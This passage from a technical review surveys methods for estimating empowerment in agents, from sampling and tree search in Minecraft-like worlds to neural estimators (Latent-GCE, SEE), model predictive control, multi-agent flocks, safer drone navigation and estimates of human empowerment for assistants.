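Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv made an early attempt in *Impoverished Empowerment*. Their method examines all short action sequences, groups those with similar outcomes, keeps one from each group and extends only those. With four actions and a horizon of 15 steps, it works in three rounds of five steps and keeps 16 sequences after each. This reduces the search from about 1.07 billion sequences to 33,792. Without noise, the sequences it kept sometimes ended close together. With a 5% chance of a random action at each step, it kept sequences that ended further apart, since a small disturbance could otherwise make one sequence end where another was meant to. However, they gave up using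 the result as a value for states, which a greedy controller needs.

In their 2014 paper, Salge and his colleagues still use empowerment but estimate it with a simpler shortcut. Their agent lives in a three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by the game Minecraft, and has 12 actions for moving, taking blocks and placing them. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, so for each state that an action could lead to, the agent simulates only 1,000 random sequences. It counts the different locations where they end and takes the logarithm of that count as its estimate of empowerment. This works because the world is deterministic, so the agent can always reach a location again by repeating the sequence that led there from the same state.

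The estimate can be too low but never too high. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), then m sequences find on average

Σₛ [1 − (1 − p(s))^m]

different states. One of the authors' test cases has ten reachable states, one with a probability of 91% and nine with 1% each. A hundred samples find 6.7 of them on average, which gives about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3. If all ten are equally likely, 50 samples find nearly all of them.

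Salge and colleagues see some advantage in this bias, because it favours states from which many different sequences lead to each destination, so one blocked path matters less. The random errors also help a greedy agent leave a local peak.

Salge and his colleagues report varied behaviour for a controller without a goal. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases, while one that could fly cleared blocks out of its way. An agent on a small strip of land beside a stream of lava picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. It avoided the lava without any explicit penalty, because a dead agent has no empowerment. When lava spread across the whole surface, different runs ended with the agent on an island, in tunnels or behind a dam. These are representative runs, and the paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

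An empowerment-driven agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface because it could never get back out of a hole. Oddly, its empowerment estimate still included all the places it could reach by digging.

### Tree search

Random sampling works poorly when the way to a large area begins with a few specific moves. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), address this by making each sample depend on earlier ones. UCT, short for "upper confidence bound applied to trees", is a rule from game-playing programs for dividing effort between promising moves and neglected ones. The method arranges the action sequences in a tree and records, at every branch, which end states it has found there. Once it has tried each branch at a fork, it follows the one with the highest score:

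(states found ÷ visits) + 0.01 × √(log(total visits) ÷ visits)

The first term favours branches that keep leading to different states, and the second favours branches with few visits. When the computing budget runs out, the agent takes whichever first action leads to the most end states.

Salge and his colleagues also tried three modifications. One gives a branch extra credit for states that its neighbours haven't reached. Another counts the states along the way as well as the final ones, and the third tries all 12 actions at the last step.

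They compared the variants against an exhaustive search in 1,000 random worlds, using sequences of four actions. The exhaustive search needed 22,621 calls to the simulator, each of which advances the world by one action. They then repeatedly halved the number of calls allowed. With the fewest calls, about 25% of each variant's choices were optimal, and the chosen action led to about 70% as many reachable states as the best one. Both figures are close to what guessing would achieve.

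With slightly larger budgets, the second and third modifications helped most, because they get more information from each sequence. The credit for new states became useful at medium budgets. Close to the full budget, the variants that tried every last action clearly outperformed the others, and random sampling became more competitive.

The bridge test is closer to the method's intended use. An agent stands on a small platform in a lake of lava, and a narrow bridge leads to a much larger area. Going towards the bridge is clearly the best choice, but a horizon of ten steps allows about 62 billion action sequences, too many to compare exhaustively. Crossing the bridge takes a specific run of four actions, and a random sequence has a 1 in 20,736 chance of starting with it. A budget of 10,000 calls is enough for about a thousand full sequences, so random sampling usually misses the bridge.

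Over 100 runs, random sampling made the right first move 2% of the time, the basic tree search stayed below 5%, and the search with all three modifications reached 52%. The basic search did poorly because nothing leads it to favour the bridge until one of its sequences has crossed it.

Salge and colleagues restrict the method to discrete, deterministic worlds, where counting end states is enough, and leave noisy ones to future work.

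## What have learned estimators added?

The methods described so far enumerate, sample or differentiate at one state, then start again at the next. Training a neural network spreads this work over many states, so estimating empowerment at a new state takes little more than one pass through the network. The network can also learn from recorded experience, without equations of motion. The older line of work trains a network to raise a lower bound on the capacity instead of computing it exactly. The newer one keeps the 2013 formula and learns the matrix that goes into it.

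### Guessing the actions from the outcome

If someone can work out from an outcome which actions an agent took, those actions made a difference. Variational estimators train a network to do this. Given the starting state r and the later reading s, the network assigns a probability q(a | s, r) to each action sequence a. If the agent draws its sequences from a distribution ω(a | r), then

I(A; S | r) ≥ average of log₂( q(a | s, r) / ω(a | r) )

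The right-hand side is the variational lower bound, which is below the mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p(a | s, r) and the network's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Training the network narrows the gap and does not require knowing p.

For the light switch with working wiring, the true value is one bit. A network that gives the correct switch position a probability of 90% yields a bound of log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. An untrained network that gives it 50% yields zero, and one that gives it only 10% yields −2.3 bits.

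The bound holds for one particular ω. A second network has to learn the best ω to approach the capacity, and a third has to learn the policy that leads the agent to empowered states. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied this approach to empowerment in 2015, for open-loop sequences. Maximilian Karl and colleagues introduced a version in 2017 for policies that react along the way, which needs differentiable dynamics.

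The main problem for a controller is that the gap varies between states. The network is usually most accurate where it has the most data, so a well-sampled state with few options can score higher than a poorly sampled one with many. The three networks also train at the same time, so every change in one alters what the others have to learn.

### Learning the channel matrix

Ruihan Zhao, Kevin Lu, Pieter Abbeel and Stas Tiomkin took the other route in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Their method, Latent-GCE (latent Gaussian channel empowerment), trains one network to produce the channel matrix for any state. It repeats five steps:

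1. The current policy acts, and the method records a state, the next H actions and the state that follows them.
2. One encoder turns each state, which may be an image, into a list of numbers f(s). Another turns each action sequence into a list g(a). Decoders reverse both, and training penalises reconstruction errors so that the encodings keep the relevant information.
3. A further network maps f(s) to a matrix G. Training penalises the squared difference between G·g(a) and the encoding of the state that actually followed.
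4. Singular value decomposition and water-filling turn G into an empowerment value, as in 2013.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses these values as rewards and adjusts the policy.

Zhao and his co-authors first compared Latent-GCE with the two variational methods on simple systems. All three brought a ball to the centre of a box, where it can move freely in every direction, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum upright. The pendulum's empowerment landscape settled after about 200,000 simulated steps and the policy after about a million. For a pole attached to a moving cart, the empowerment reward worked about as well as a reward for keeping the pole upright.

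They also compared the landscapes with what they call the ground truth, which for the pendulum is the three-step linear formula from the 2013 paper. Agreement with it shows that the network has learned the matrix, but is little evidence that the linear formula is right. The comparison favours the method built on that formula. Karl's method also produced a similar landscape, though a less smooth one.

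Zhao and colleagues also ran each method with 10 random seeds and measured how much the average empowerment varied between them. They divided the variation by the mean because the methods' outputs are on different scales. Latent-GCE varied least and settled fastest. This stability is useful in a reward signal, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate, since a formula that always gave 3 bits would not vary at all.

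The encoders were needed only for the two harder systems. The first was a pendulum that the agent saw as images of 64 by 64 pixels, two frames at a time so that it could detect motion. The decoded predictions matched the real images for several torque sequences, and the policy learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. The second was a simulated one-legged hopper, which Latent-GCE kept standing for 200 steps, with a horizon of 64 steps. The only comparison was with random actions, which made the hopper fall, so the test doesn't show an advantage over other estimators.

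### Is the estimate unbiased?

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, in contrast to variational bounds, but give no proof. It avoids the variational gap, but it cannot be unbiased with limited data. For example, if an agent has no control, its true matrix is zero and so is its empowerment. Any error in the learned matrix makes the estimate positive, and since no estimate can be negative, the average is too high.

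Even with unlimited data, the result would be correct only if the encoded channel were linear and Gaussian, with the noise the formula assumes. Training encourages linearity but doesn't guarantee it, and the method doesn't estimate the noise. If the encoder doubled all its outputs and the decoder halved them, the reconstructions would stay the same but the singular values would double. For one channel with a gain of 1 and a power limit of 1, empowerment would rise from 0.50 to 1.16 bits with no change in the agent or its world. The prediction penalty discourages large encodings, so the training losses determine the scale, regardless of the noise in any real sensor.

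This can change the ranking of states as well as their values in bits. Enlarging the encoding has the same effect as raising the power limit P. In the worked pendulum example, the hanging position overtakes the upright one when P is high enough.

The printed formula also has no term for how the system would move if the agent did nothing (its drift). A learned action encoding can add such a term by keeping one of its numbers constant, but water-filling would then treat the drift as something the agent controls.

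### Larger worlds

The most recent comparison favours a new variational method. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace action sequences with skills, which are policies that react to the current state and differ according to a label z. A classifier learns to infer z from a starting state and a later one, which gives a lower bound on the information that z carries about the future. A separate policy receives this estimate as its reward. In each training episode, this policy moves the agent to a promising state, then a random skill takes over to test how much the agent can do from there.

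Ji and colleagues tested the method, called SEE, against Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method on simulated robots. In a closed arena, SEE's four-legged robot walked to the centre and stayed there, while with the older methods it barely moved. When only the position of a ball counted towards empowerment, SEE's robot went to the ball. Latent-GCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where empowerment should be low. In a third test, only SEE kept a robot gripper close to a set of blocks. Ji and colleagues attribute Latent-GCE's difficulties to its need for data on many action sequences in highly empowered regions, a need that becomes harder to meet as the number of variables grows.

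SEE also learned to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After a billion steps it reached 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without a reward from the game. It gathered materials, made tools and sometimes built a shelter.

These results are good evidence of useful behaviour in large worlds, but there were no exact empowerment values to check the estimates against. A more flexible classifier, which could in principle give a tighter bound, made the behaviour worse because it picked up tiny differences between states. With all 42 of the robot's variables included, even a classifier that followed the definition more closely gave high values without meaningful behaviour. The robot experiments therefore used a looser version, with variables that the researchers chose for each task.

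Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Empowerment* why tiny differences are a problem. They prove that a continuous world can offer any number of distinct skills whose outcomes all lie arbitrarily close together. Empowerment then has no upper limit, yet the skills are useless for any goal whose reward changes smoothly from place to place. For discrete worlds, however, they prove that if rewards are random and no state is special, the expected reward from the best skill has a guaranteed minimum that grows with the mutual information. This partly supports the conjecture in the 2013 survey chapter that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals.

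### Planning with the linear formula

Other researchers have kept the linear-Gaussian calculation and changed the controller around it. In model predictive control, a standard technique in robotics, the controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Chung and colleagues sample many variations of the current plan, linearise the dynamics along each one and use water-filling to score it. They can also add a score for a particular task.

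This needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, which make up the matrix. Controllers that climb the gradient of empowerment also need second derivatives, because they have to differentiate the matrix itself. The 2013 greedy controller needed only first derivatives too, because it compared a few candidate actions instead of climbing the gradient.

The hopping robot that recovered from a fall with this controller settled in a crouch, which had more empowerment than standing straight. Chung and his co-authors report success rates for three kinds of pendulum but not for the hopper. Each cell below gives the share of time spent within 0.1 radians of upright after the initial swing-up, over ten seeds. The first figure is for empowerment alone, and the second is for empowerment combined with a task score that rewards only being upright.

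| Sampling method | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

The task score alone never worked because a hanging pendulum is very unlikely to swing up by chance, so nearly every plan scored zero. Empowerment guided the search, and the task score then helped keep the pendulum in place. But the sampling method matters a great deal, and empowerment alone almost completely failed on the double pendulum.

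Chung and colleagues also report that the controller needs many parallel simulations and is very sensitive to the horizon, and that longer horizons are not always better. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) sums empowerment over every horizon instead of choosing one, with less weight on longer horizons. This requires a separate capacity for each horizon, which the paper calculates exactly in small gridworlds.

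*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear formula to groups by treating the other agents' actions as extra, correlated noise on each agent's channel. Each agent's best use of its power depends on what the others do, so the algorithm applies water-filling to one agent after another until the results stop changing. The computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents, but in a simulated flock of 125, about nine in ten pairs were far enough apart to have almost no effect on each other, so the algorithm could skip them.

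Flock members that maximised their own empowerment formed two streams moving in opposite directions. In a smaller experiment with two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other pendulum could then reach the upright position with motors too weak to get it there alone.

### Safer navigation

Zhao and colleagues tested whether empowerment could make an agent more cautious. A ball had to reach a goal on the far side of a thick wall with two tunnels. The narrow tunnel offered the shorter route. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times the empowerment of the current state. As β increased, the agent came to prefer the longer route through the wider tunnel.

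The weight β must be chosen carefully, because the agent stops receiving the bonus when it reaches the goal and the episode ends. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, staying indefinitely in a state with empowerment E is worth about 20βE. If that exceeds 1, the agent does better by never finishing. The test also didn't measure accidents, since bumping into a wall only slowed the ball.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, did measure collisions, using a simulated drone. They estimate empowerment from the volume of reachable states rather than with a Gaussian channel. In a world without randomness, adding the same small noise everywhere makes empowerment equal to the logarithm of that volume, plus a constant. Their method simulates many short flights from the current state, estimates the volume the drone can reach without crashing, and multiplies the ordinary navigation reward by log(c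 × volume). A smaller c makes the drone more cautious. Because the simulated flights include crashes, the method accounts for walls that derivatives at zero action would miss.

On 100 maps, the drone trained with the ordinary reward succeeded 82% of the time and took 6.6 seconds on average to clear the obstacle. With the most cautious setting, it succeeded 99% of the time, took 7.6 seconds on average, and spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. This is a large improvement for a small delay, but the ordinary reward had no explicit penalty for flying close to walls. Daubt and Redder say they have not yet compared their method with other safety methods or tested it on a real drone.

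### Estimating a person's empowerment

In these tests, the agent protects its own freedom of movement. Protecting a person's, as Salge and Polani proposed in 2017, also requires a model of what that person can do and sense. Recent work mostly simplifies the problem by estimating *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, without maximising over possible behaviours. This takes much less computation, but it can miss unused options. Someone who could take any of five doors but always takes the same one has a capacity of 2.3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero.

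Even this requires knowing how the person behaves. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing assistant that learns to fill in predictable text and leave the real choices to the user. The method needs the probability of what the user would write next, which it estimates with a pre-trained language model, using a single sample instead of an average. This takes very little compute, but one sample is noisy, and the result can only be as good as the model's predictions of that particular user.

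Better evidence on accuracy comes from language-model agents, whose behaviour researchers can record in bulk. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) convert an agent's observations and actions into vectors. They train two scores, one for how well an observation predicts a later one and another for how well the observation and action together predict it. The difference between the scores estimates how much the action matters. In gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact values are available, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. In web browsing, where no exact values are available, the estimates rose with task success. Song and colleagues note that imperfect training can bias the estimates. Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between them is neither a lower nor an upper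 bound.

Estimating empowerment takes more work when an assistant's actions affect other people. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) report in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the simulated environments. To avoid this, the assistant would need a model and an empowerment estimate for everyone it might affect.

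Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a robot can make the wrong choice even when it computes empowerment exactly. In their example, a robot can give a person either a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or access to all four goals the person might have. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the goals 3.70, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches. These figures count every distinguishable path. The robot would make the same choice if it counted only final states, as in the original definition, because the switches would provide 6 bits and the goals 2.3.
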